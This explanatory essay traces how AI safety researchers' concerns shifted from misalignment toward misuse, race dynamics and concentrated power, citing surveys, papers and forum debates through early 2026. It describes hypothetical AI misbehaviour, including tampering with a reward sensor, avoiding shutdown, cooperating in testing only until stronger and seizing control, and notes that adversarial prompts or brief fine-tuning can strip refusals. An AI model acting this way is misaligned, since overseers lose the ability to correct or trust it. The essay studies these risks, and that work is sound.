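# Why many researchers came to see misuse and concentrated power as the main AI risks

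## What AI safety researchers feared before 2023

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field developed in the 2000s and 2010s in a handful of institutes, foundations and internet forums, with little connection at first to mainstream computer science. Until about 2022, most of its writing was about the risk that people would build a very capable AI system whose goals differed from their own. Since then, many researchers have given more weight to the risk that people might use AI systems that work as intended to attack others or take power permanently, or might cut corners in a race to build them. How big a change this is depends on what researchers believed beforehand, and they disagreed more than the field's best-known books suggest.

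### The main terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a simple example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. Carlsmith distinguished misalignment from incompetence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, because it was still trying to do what its designers wanted.

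Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues give the example of spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to a particular victim. Tailoring takes labour, so fraudsters have had to choose between sending many crude messages and a few convincing ones. If an AI system does the tailoring, they can send convincing messages in bulk.

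Concentrated power means that a person or small group gains control over a state, an economy or the world, and others cannot check that control. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford, gave the example of a "robust totalitarianism" in which a regime combines lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors.

Race dynamics arise when competition pushes developers or states to move faster and take more risk than each would choose alone. A laboratory that wants six more months for safety tests has a reason to skip them if it expects a rival to release first.

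An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war between AI-equipped powers that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived its founding.

### The classic misalignment argument

The argument that put misalignment at the centre of the field starts from a very capable system. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A system could therefore plan far better than any human and have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. Bostrom thought such a system would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values, because its goal is so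 simple.

An AI system could be dangerous even if its developers meant no harm, because the goal they specify may differ from the one they intend. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) illustrated this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns whatever behaviour raises a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player learned to play well because its reward was the game score. A more capable system that could act outside the game might find another formally correct solution. It could alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always showed the maximum, then avoid being switched off or repaired for as long as possible.

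The next step in the argument is that power helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members who stood up red in the face to object. Bostrom extended the reasoning from survival to four other things that a capable system would find useful whatever its final goal: keeping its goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Even modest goals offer limited protection. A system that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there were 32.

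A little experimental evidence supported this. Carlsmith cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the agents learned to control both the blocks and the ramps. These resources were toys, so the result illustrates the logic but gives little evidence about how dangerous such behavior is.

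On this argument, a fault becomes a catastrophe because people may get only one chance to correct it. Bostrom pointed out that a system may cooperate while that serves its goal and stop once it expects to do better without humans, so good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence of how it will behave later. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) centred on the lack of a second chance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Engineers usually learn from failures, but no one would survive to learn from the first failure of a system able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky also argued that restraint by the leading developer would only delay the danger, because two years after the leader could destroy the world, five other developers could too.

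Bostrom's two theses concern what is possible and what is useful to a capable system. They leave open how likely real developers are to build a system with a bad goal and then fail to stop it, and this is where sympathetic readers parted company. Carlsmith broke the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.
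2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with very costly results.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The probability of a chain like this falls quickly with each step. Six steps at 60% each, for example, multiply to just under 5%, about the same as Carlsmith's own total in April 2021. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10%. Yudkowsky, writing a month later, thought existing methods were not on course to give even a fair chance of leaving any survivors.

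Carlsmith also doubted the common comparison of humans facing a cleverer AI to chimpanzees facing humans, because developers control much of how they build and train AI systems, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. A safe system also need not share all its designers' values, since it might shut down or ask for guidance in situations they had not planned for. Carlsmith saw promise in intent alignment, the narrower aim of building an AI system that tries to do what its operator wants.

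### Misuse, war and racing in the same years

The other fears also predated 2023. In the post announcing that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority, Karnofsky listed misuse as the first danger and accidents as the second. Karnofsky wrote that AI-accelerated technology could do nearly limitless damage in the hands of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". But Karnofsky also warned against letting misuse dominate the discussion, and had the rough impression that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, though likely enough to matter given the stakes.

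The first broad treatment of misuse came two years later. Brundage and 25 co-authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, examined attacks on computers, in the physical world and on politics. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, allow new ones and make attackers harder to identify. The political cases already included surveillance and repression by authoritarian states. They distinguished their work from the AI safety research of the time, which they described as a literature on unintended harms. But the report covered only about the next five years, and it left out races between developers and conflicts that escalate out of control. It was about security, and most of the harms it described fell far short of existential catastrophe.

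Dafoe's agenda of the same year did deal with the extreme cases, listing four sources of catastrophe: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems not fully aligned with human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone gives up what they care about to keep up with competitors. Dafoe argued that because safety work probably takes time and money, the risk of a misaligned system is likely to be much greater if laboratories and countries are competing to deploy first.

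Some researchers also feared that AI could lead to war. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists one way this could happen using only technology that existed at the time. Image analysis and other methods could reveal most of the submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Countries rely on those submarines to strike back after a nuclear attack, so a rival that can find them may come to believe it could strike first without retaliation. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone setting out to misuse one. Safety writers had tended to sort dangers into accidents and misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that effects on nuclear deterrence did not fit neatly under either heading.

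Although these ideas were in print, most AI safety researchers and reading lists focused on other risks. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists (a movement of donors and researchers that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff), Daniel Dewey began with how powerful actors might use AI, explaining that the community had historically given this less emphasis. Dafoe's own group at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a core of five full-time researchers in 2018, according to its annual report. Most of the nineteen entries in *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), compiled by the research group AI Impacts, concerned misalignment. The list, which was marked as incomplete, included neither Dafoe's agenda nor the malicious-use report.

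The difference in attention reflected a disagreement about which problems mattered most. The researcher Andrew Critch argued that the field should concentrate on situations with many people and many AI systems, rather than on making one system do what its designers intend. Carlsmith disagreed, and would have felt "substantially better" about the future if researchers had solved only that second problem. Anyone who shares Carlsmith's view will treat misuse and concentrated power as serious but secondary, while anyone who agrees with Critch will think that solving alignment leaves much of the danger in place.

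The lists of risks have changed little since then. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists loss of control, misuse, great-power war and authoritarian lock-in, all of which Dafoe would have recognised in 2018. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

### What 75 researchers thought in August 2020

The best measure of opinion within the field before ChatGPT comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They published in June 2021 but collected the answers in August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how probable each of these explanations was:

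- "Superintelligence": a single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue targets that are simple to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
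- War: humans fight a war that developments in AI made possible or much worse.
- Misuse: one or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war.
- Other.

The scenario about easy-to-measure goals is the least intuitive. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander (2021) illustrated it with a robot policeman that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and responds by making crimes as hard as possible to report.

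No scenario stood out as the most likely. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other." The first three scenarios all involve AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control against human wishes, and the median total for those three was 50%. That is well above the sum of their medians, which is possible because different respondents favored different takeover scenarios. Misaligned AI was therefore still the largest group of fears, with about half the probability.

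Respondents also disagreed more than the similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Alexander, who had seen the full paper before publication, reported that people in policy leaned somewhat towards war and misuse and people in technical work towards alignment failures, with a gap of perhaps 10% against 15%. He also reported a median of about 10% for an AI-caused catastrophe. Someone whose estimates matched both medians would have put the chance of an existential AI takeover at roughly 5%.

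Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. At least part of the movement away from the classic picture therefore came before ChatGPT and cannot be a reaction to it or to the politics that followed. But the figure does not show that 69% had become less worried about misalignment. Some of the lost probability may have gone to the other two takeover scenarios. Some of the fall may also be arithmetic, because new scenarios leave less probability for the old ones, and Clarke and colleagues noted that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. They also cautioned that respondents might simply have come to expect some other catastrophe first, without finding the original scenario any less plausible. And not everyone was moving in the same direction, since Carlsmith's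 estimate at least doubled between 2021 and 2022.

Clarke and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the survey. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random. The scenarios overlap, and Clarke later warned against using the percentages to set priorities because, for example, better cooperation between states would probably make both war and misalignment less likely. Clarke and colleagues also thought it was probably a mistake to label one scenario "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios.

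The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" was a more awkward problem, because it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if someone had built one. One respondent commented on the LessWrong copy of the survey that they had been unsure whether to count such cases. The authors had meant to include them and agreed that they should have said so. If some respondents counted them and others did not, the inconsistency affects the figure for war most.

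The survey's most important limitation for understanding the later shift is that it had no separate category for concentrated power. The misuse scenario pointed readers to Karnofsky's post, which mentions authoritarians and terrorists together, and some respondents put oppressive outcomes under "other". Samuel Martin read all of those written answers for a later study, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, and created a totalitarianism category for those that described a world too stable rather than too chaotic. How much probability respondents gave these outcomes is unknown, so today's fear of concentrated power can't be compared with a number from 2020.

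## The argument that obedient AI strengthens whoever commands it

Many researchers defined an aligned AI system as one that does what its operator wants. Much then depends on what the operator wants, which is one reason to fear concentrated power. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers and forum writers used this observation to argue that solving alignment would leave a large danger in place and might even increase it.

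### What intent alignment leaves open

Much of the debate starts from a definition in Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system, A, aligned with a human operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared A to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. An assistant who makes mistakes still counts as aligned, like Carlsmith's money-losing trading system. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges.

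Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow. In earlier work he had used "alignment" for the problem of building systems that share human values, which includes working out what those values are. He left out the extra problems because he thought they were much less urgent and probably called for different techniques.

Under the narrow definition, H can be anyone. A system that helps a tyrant find dissidents is intent aligned with the tyrant. A value-aligned system, which acts on good or widely shared values even against its operator's wishes, would refuse. The two kinds of system behave differently only when the operator wants something bad, so people who picture a decent operator can easily confuse them. Carlsmith had the impression that people sometimes did. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking drew a similar contrast between parents, who usually want what is good for their children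 but do not take orders from them, and employees, who may carry out the orders of a chief executive whose politics they reject.

Christiano never presented intent alignment as a guarantee that things would go well. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said he mostly thought about alignment but could imagine other ways for AI to go poorly.

Bad outcomes are also hard to sort into the operator's fault and the machine's. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagined a businessman called Bob who can buy an AI strategist that will rescue his company. Bob suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, and he buys one anyway. The systems' only goal turns out to be that certain businesses nominally succeed, and they eventually use the universe's resources for that. The disaster required both the AI's strange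 goal and Bob's choice to put a thriving business ahead of a risk he knew about. Bob isn't malicious, and many people in his position would do the same.

### The premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Developers will build AI systems that follow orders, because such systems are easier to build than systems with good values of their own and because they serve the developers better.
2. A very capable system that follows orders multiplies the power of whoever gives them.
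3. Some of the people giving orders have malicious or narrow aims, or will come to have them.
4. So success at intent alignment leaves the danger from people in place, and may enlarge it.

The first half of the conclusion is modest, but the second half depends on misaligned AI being less useful to a would-be dictator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives a reason to think it would be. Seizing and holding a country takes a long plan with many steps, and an operator cannot carry out such a plan with an AGI that does not reliably pursue the operator's goals. This kind of misuse therefore becomes possible only once alignment works reasonably well.

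Part of the case for the first premise is that developers have a commercial reason to build obedient systems. A firm that pays for an AI accountant wants its accounts done, and would not pay for one that spent its time on whatever helped humanity most. Obedient systems are also easier to correct. A developer can tell one to stop, or to explain a plan before acting on it, but has to get a system's values right the first time if it will act on them without taking orders. The obedient system is meant to behave like a sensible employee who, if told to cut a factory's costs, comes back with options rather than selling the machinery. People who run AI projects also presumably like their own values somewhat better than the average of everyone's, which gives them another reason to build systems that obey them.

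Making an AI obedient is complicated, though. A system whose highest goal is to carry out its latest order has a reason to stop anyone from cancelling that order, much as Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to stay switched on. A developer could rank future orders above the current one, but then the system has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot receive orders while it is off. Developers could add a still higher rule about shutting down on request, but even people who favour this approach find such a ranked list clumsy.

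*The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about profit-seeking developers, and its readers also disputed how much easier obedience would be. One commenter thought humanity's common values would be an easier target than one person's wishes, because those values are more stable and better documented. Another thought the technical work was the same in both cases, so the outcome would depend on who ran the project. If the second commenter is right, only developers' interests support the first premise, but they are probably enough, since the developers make the choice.

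**How much power obedience would confer.** The philosopher Simon Friederich made a detailed case for the second premise in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023). He argued that someone with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could hold far more power than any present technology confers, including nuclear weapons. AGI could be more precise than nuclear weapons, and might let its operator manipulate or displace the people who control existing arsenals.

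Friederich wrote that the operator might use the system as a weapon, or set up a lasting dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance against opponents at home and AI-enabled military superiority against those abroad. Dictatorships often become unstable when several people hope to succeed the ruler, but AI-assisted research into longer life might postpone that problem too. In a third scenario, the dictator hands the system more and more autonomy because it handles threats more efficiently than the dictator can, until the AI itself is in control.

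Friederich considered each of these speculative and did not claim that any particular one was likely, but argued that some lasting global catastrophe from misuse becomes probable over time. The argument relied on Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one condition to another, and state risks, which last as long as a condition does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, since the danger falls to nearly zero once people know how to build aligned systems and do so. Misuse is a state risk, because aligned AGI could be abused for as long as it existed, and a benevolent first operator could change for the worse or have a worse successor.

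Laws about who may use the system do not remove this risk. Suppose a democracy allows only its elected leaders to use the most powerful systems, and only for approved purposes. If a leader ignores these rules, an intent-aligned system will still obey, and other people will have to resist a leader who has AGI. Friederich compared such a system to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules governing its use.

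This argument also gives researchers a reason to change priorities even if misalignment is likely. Developers want to avoid a catastrophically misaligned system for their own sake, although competition may make them careless. They have no comparable reason to give up control of a system that obeys them. Friederich therefore thought that democracies should start regulating AGI developers immediately if concentrated power is the larger risk, but focus on slowing development if misalignment is. Researchers who think the two dangers are equally large can still put more effort into the one that developers won't address on their own.

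The third premise is that the people in command would be bad enough to misuse AI. It looks the safest premise because some people are malicious, but those people would also have to end up in command. *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* suggested how they might. The first people with access to the strongest systems would have an obvious interest in making themselves smarter and longer-lived, and could then use those advantages to gather more resources. If several of them competed, the winner would tend to be whoever was willing to do anything to win. One commenter objected that power mostly frees people to do what they were already inclined to do, and that some billionaires do seem to be trying to help others. Another expected the winners to keep everyone else in material comfort, since that would take almost none of their resources, but expected everyone else to lose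 any say over the universe beyond Earth. That would be much milder than extinction, but still a permanent loss of most of what humanity might have done.

### When many people have obedient AGI

By 2024, forum writers were debating a version of the argument in which obedient AI is dangerous even if nobody has a monopoly on it. The owners of the first order-following AGI could use it to prevent anyone else from building one, a step safety researchers call a "pivotal act". But unless the system is enormously powerful, this would mean sabotaging foreign projects and then monitoring the world for new ones, perhaps at the risk of nuclear war, and the owners may be unable or unwilling to do it. If they don't stop the others, more AGIs appear under more owners, and each AGI can improve itself. Eventually one owner orders an AGI to hide, build up its strength and attack before anyone else does.

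The chance that someone gives such an order rises with the number of owners. If each owner has a probability *q* of giving one in any year, the chance that at least one of *n* owners has done so within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*). For example, if *q* is one in a thousand, the chance over fifty years is about 36% with nine owners, the number of states with nuclear weapons, and over 99% with a hundred. The formula assumes that owners act independently, and the chance of an order equals the chance of a catastrophe only if one order is enough to cause it.

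Critics found a tension in this story. If a later attacker can defeat everyone else by striking first, the first owner should have found it fairly easy to stop them all at the start. The best answer is that prevention could be possible but bloody, so decent owners keep putting it off until a ruthless one acts. This seems right, but it still requires attack to stay easier than defence as AI improves. One critic thought that was plausible for biological weapons but much less so for most other technologies.

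### A worked example

These arguments are sometimes taken to show that people have become more dangerous than AI systems. An invented example helps to separate that claim from others that sound like it. Suppose that if alignment fails, there is a 40% chance of AI takeover and no chance of human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain decisive control over everyone else. If alignment succeeds, there is a 10% chance of human takeover and no chance of AI takeover. The overall risks then depend on how likely alignment is to succeed:

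| Chance that alignment succeeds | AI takeover | Human takeover | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 80% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 90% | 4% | 9% | 13% |

When the chance of successfully aligning AI rises from 50% to 90%, human takeover becomes the larger risk, although the total risk falls by almost half. The overall chance of human takeover rises from 5% to 9% only because aligned AI has become more likely. The chance of human takeover given aligned AI remains 10%, and nobody in the example has become more ambitious or better placed to seize power.

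The ranking can also flip even if human takeover becomes no more likely. Some forms of repression probably need much weaker AI than an AI takeover would, so suppose instead that human takeover has a 10% chance whether or not alignment succeeds. The same progress on alignment then cuts the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 4%, below the unchanged 10% for human takeover. So a researcher who now ranks misuse and concentrated power as the main risks may have become more worried about them, or may only have become less worried about AI takeover.

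With the original numbers in this example, better alignment always lowers the total. The strong form of the argument requires better alignment to raise the total, which would happen only if the probability of human takeover given success were higher than the probability of AI takeover given failure, which is 40% here.

These probabilities don't measure how bad each outcome would be. If a human takeover were more than four times as bad as an AI takeover, better alignment would increase the expected harm in the original example, because 40% is four times 10%. Few people would put the ratio that high, but researchers disagree about which outcome is worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note marked as rough, leaned towards the view in its title because the AI models of the time seemed kinder and more honest than most people. Developers had rewarded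 the models for these traits, while evolution had often rewarded humans for selfishness.

However, the comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power. An AI takeover would be evidence that at least part of the system's training had failed. People willing to take over the world are more likely than average to be narcissistic or callous, and humans are more prone than AI systems to sadism and revenge. Forethought also acknowledged a weakness in its own case. Developers were likely to train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward results, which might produce systems that fill the future with things of no value to anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several researchers had discussed the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

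### Would better values or refusals block bad orders?

An obvious reply to this argument is that developers could build systems that refuse bad orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung showed that this reply succeeds at the level of definitions. They described an alignment target as the group whose goals an AI system is supposed to serve. A system aligned to a company's board leaves everyone else exposed, but the target could instead include everyone whose interests matter morally. The meaning of "alignment" therefore cannot establish that aligned AI is dangerous. Whether it is depends on whom developers will align their systems to and how firmly, which is an empirical question.

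Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung gathered discouraging evidence about how firmly AI models refuse harmful requests. AI companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the training in harmlessness is supposed to make them refuse. But these aims can conflict, and users exploit the conflicts with adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's training. People who can train a model further can also overwrite its refusals with a tiny amount of additional data. In 2025, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung saw no solution to adversarial prompts in sight, though that may prove too pessimistic. Even perfect resistance to such prompts would constrain only people who have no other way to control the model. Developers can retrain it or alter its internal representations, and so can a thief who has copied its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

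The same alignment techniques can instil good or bad dispositions in an AI system. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model provides the feedback used in training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pointed out that the researchers who developed this method had acknowledged that it would also make harmful systems easier to train. Such research makes it easier for whoever trains an AI system to shape its behaviour, including what it will refuse to do.

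Building good values more deeply into AI would help, but a small group would still control how the system was trained, according to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI). If, as hoped, this group were not yet strong enough to escape oversight, a law could require developers to open their training to audit and to steer the system towards valuing liberal democracy. It is far from clear how such a law would work or who could enforce it.

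A system that protects democracy against its own developers also poses a technical problem, because it has to resist their attempts to change its values about democracy. If the developers have made a mistake in its values, that resistance could prevent them from correcting it, which was one of the original fears about misaligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described a related trade-off. A system that matches its operators' goals only at the start is less useful for a long campaign of misuse than one that keeps up as those goals change, but it may soon be misaligned.

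Friederich accepted this drawback and proposed building AGI that is not intent aligned with anyone. It would respect human rights and resist capture, somewhat as good universities resist politicians who try to impose an ideology on them. Friederich called the result symbiosis, and preferred to talk about rights and laws because "values" gave less guidance. Friederich admitted that the proposal was tentative. It also carried a serious danger, because democracies would ideally develop such systems before their rivals did, and hurrying makes catastrophic misalignment more likely.

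The forum writers disagreed about which kind of alignment should come first. Some argued that intent alignment could lead to value alignment, because an obedient AGI could help its operators work it out. Others thought that solving intent alignment first would make value alignment less likely, because owners of obedient AGI would lose power if systems serving democratically chosen values replaced theirs. The owners would have a motive and powerful means to obstruct the change. Both outcomes are possible, and which one happens would depend heavily on who the owners were and whether anyone could still overrule them.

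### Would rivals check one another?

Whoever commands obedient AI may still face competition. Several companies and states are building advanced AI, and powerful actors have always had rivals. Sceptics of the argument point out that technology has become far more powerful without any one state or firm gaining control of everything. The benefits of inventions tend to spread, and compromise usually takes fewer resources and carries less risk than conquest.

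AI could change the conditions that made compromise attractive. Human rivals have roughly similar mental abilities, and none can become ten times cleverer during a war. The owner of a self-improving AI system might gain that kind of advantage before rivals noticed. Whether this is realistic depends on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves and how quickly the owner's rivals can copy the improvements.

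Nuclear deterrence is an encouraging precedent, because the states with nuclear weapons have avoided using them on one another and have cooperated to slow their spread. Some of those who worry most about proliferation hope for something similar with AGI, such as an agreement between the United States and China to stop anyone else from building it. They think a handful of governments might coexist for a while. Friederich doubted that deterrence would work with AGI. The use of a nuclear weapon is obvious, which gives states a clear line to enforce, but an attack using AGI could be gradual and deniable, and a state that isn't sure it has been attacked cannot credibly threaten to respond.

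A balance of power between states also does little to protect the people inside them. Several governments equipped with AI could restrain one another for decades while each ruled its own population unchecked. Rivalry between states is therefore a better defence against a world dictatorship than against concentrated power in general. The same rivalry also tempts developers to cut corners on safety.

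### Would anyone really be in command?

The most radical objection is that the builders of a superintelligence would probably lose control of it, so their aims would hardly matter. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, argued this in the paper *Control Inversion*. According to a summary in Import AI (2025), the paper holds that increasingly autonomous AI systems will absorb power rather than give it to their users as tools do. If so, a race to build superintelligence to gain power would defeat its own purpose.

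A related objection is that it is unclear what obedience would mean for a superintelligent system. Suppose a magnate orders one to build a city on the Moon as fast as possible. If the system takes the order literally, it may strip the Earth for materials. If it tries to do what the magnate really wants, it has to make thousands of judgments about speed, legality and damage that the magnate has never thought about. If the system asked, the magnate's answers might vary with mood or with how it phrased the question, so the system would be influencing the wishes it was supposed to follow.

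On this view, a developer who could make a superintelligence reliably serve one person would have solved most of the alignment problem, and a developer who fell slightly short would most likely die along with everyone else. Its proponents accept that AI already helps governments watch and censor their citizens. They also accept that a perfectly aligned superintelligence in the wrong hands would be terrible, but they consider that much less likely than extinction.

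The good answers to this narrow the argument. One is that a person may not need a superintelligence to take power. Surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated police work could entrench a regime while its AI systems were still weak enough to obey. Another is that operators might keep control of a system that improves over months or years. They could ask it what a plan would lead to before approving it, and retrain the system when they disliked the result. They would have little chance for this if the system went from human level to far beyond in days.

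A commander's eventual loss of control would also do little to help everyone else. In the third of Friederich's scenarios, a dictator uses AI to remove all human opposition and then loses power to the AI. Keeping the formal right to switch the system off may not prevent this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. A ruler whose army and police had come to depend on AI would have the same problem.

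Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how long AI systems would be strong enough to let a few people overpower everyone else while still obeying those people. Someone who expects this period to be short or non-existent will see human takeover as a distraction from misalignment, while someone who expects it to last for years will see human takeover as a separate danger. Would-be rulers may also misjudge the period, and those who wrongly expect to stay in command of a system have as much reason to race for it as if they were right.

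## Why misalignment began to look more tractable, 2023 to January 2026

Obedient AI can strengthen its owner, but in 2022 many safety researchers doubted that developers would learn to make AI obey in time. By January 2026 some of them had changed their minds, and one had quit his job because he thought existing methods would be enough. Their main reason was that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, had proved easier to direct than the AI systems imagined in the classic argument.

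### What language models changed

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant by rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. With models such as OpenAI's o1, they began to add far more reinforcement learning.

In the 2010s, the leading way to train AI systems was by trial and error from the start. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts that nobody knew how to teach such a system human values, and that prominent AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether it was possible.

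Pretraining made this problem smaller because a model needs human concepts to predict human writing. A model with no representation of betrayal, for example, will be bad at predicting how a story about betrayal continues. Developers who want a model to avoid cruelty can therefore use the word instead of defining it mathematically. Anthropic relies on this when it trains its model Claude on a "constitution", a document of written principles, because a principle against harmful acts can guide only a model that already has some notion of harm.

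Language models also mostly did what people asked and then stopped. A chatbot that has summarised a report does not try to acquire more computers to check the summary, unlike the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment, which keeps gathering resources to check how many paperclips it has made.

The third change was that progress came in steps. Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* depended on there being no second chance, but companies released one model after another, each somewhat more capable than the last. If one model lies to its users, the developer can study the lies and change how it trains the next. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, expected this to continue. He thought no new model would suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are very expensive to build and they improve slowly during training. Gradual progress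 helps only as long as developers can see the failures and survive them.

### The dispute of 2023

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers began to argue about how much all this proved. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) argued that models like GPT-4 were weak AGIs that followed human values, which many people had once expected to be hard to build. Critics replied that nobody had doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett answered that this missed the point because the models carried out instructions as well as understanding them.

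One critic then pointed out that Bostrom had also predicted that AI systems would behave well while they were weak. Barnett objected that Bostrom's main example was a system that pretends to be cooperative, and that GPT-4 was clearly not pretending. But Bostrom had also described a system that would pass every early test without pretending, because it honestly tries to make its sponsor happy and does so in normal ways until it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

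How far someone should change their mind therefore depended on what the old theory had led them to expect. Suppose a researcher thinks aligning superhuman AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. They would expect well-behaved chatbots with 95% probability if it is easy and 80% if it is hard. Seeing such chatbots then raises the chance of "easy" only from 50% to 54%. If they would have expected them with only 30% probability in the hard case, the chance rises to 76%. This is why so much of the argument was about what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written ten or fifteen years earlier. Yudkowsky counted language models as slightly good news, but the success of deep learning as bad news that mattered much more, because nobody understands how such systems work inside.

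Barnett's critic made a larger concession, that AI had acquired general knowledge of the world before it became good at pursuing goals. Researchers had not known which would come first. In the critic's view, this order gave them time to study AI and to use weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. But the same success had also attracted money and sped up development, and the critic still put the chance of catastrophe above 50%.

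Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went much further than Barnett in their essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), which quotes much of the essay. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy that September for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes more capable and departs from human values.

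Belrose and Pope compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents can reward and punish a child but cannot directly change the child's brain. Developers can read and change every number in a model. They train it by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number would affect the model's score and then adjusts them all to improve it. Belrose and Pope argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the circuits holding the plan could be used to improve the score instead. Developers can also reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope further argued that human values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years, so a model should learn them before it becomes dangerous. Each generation of controllable AI could then help to control the next.

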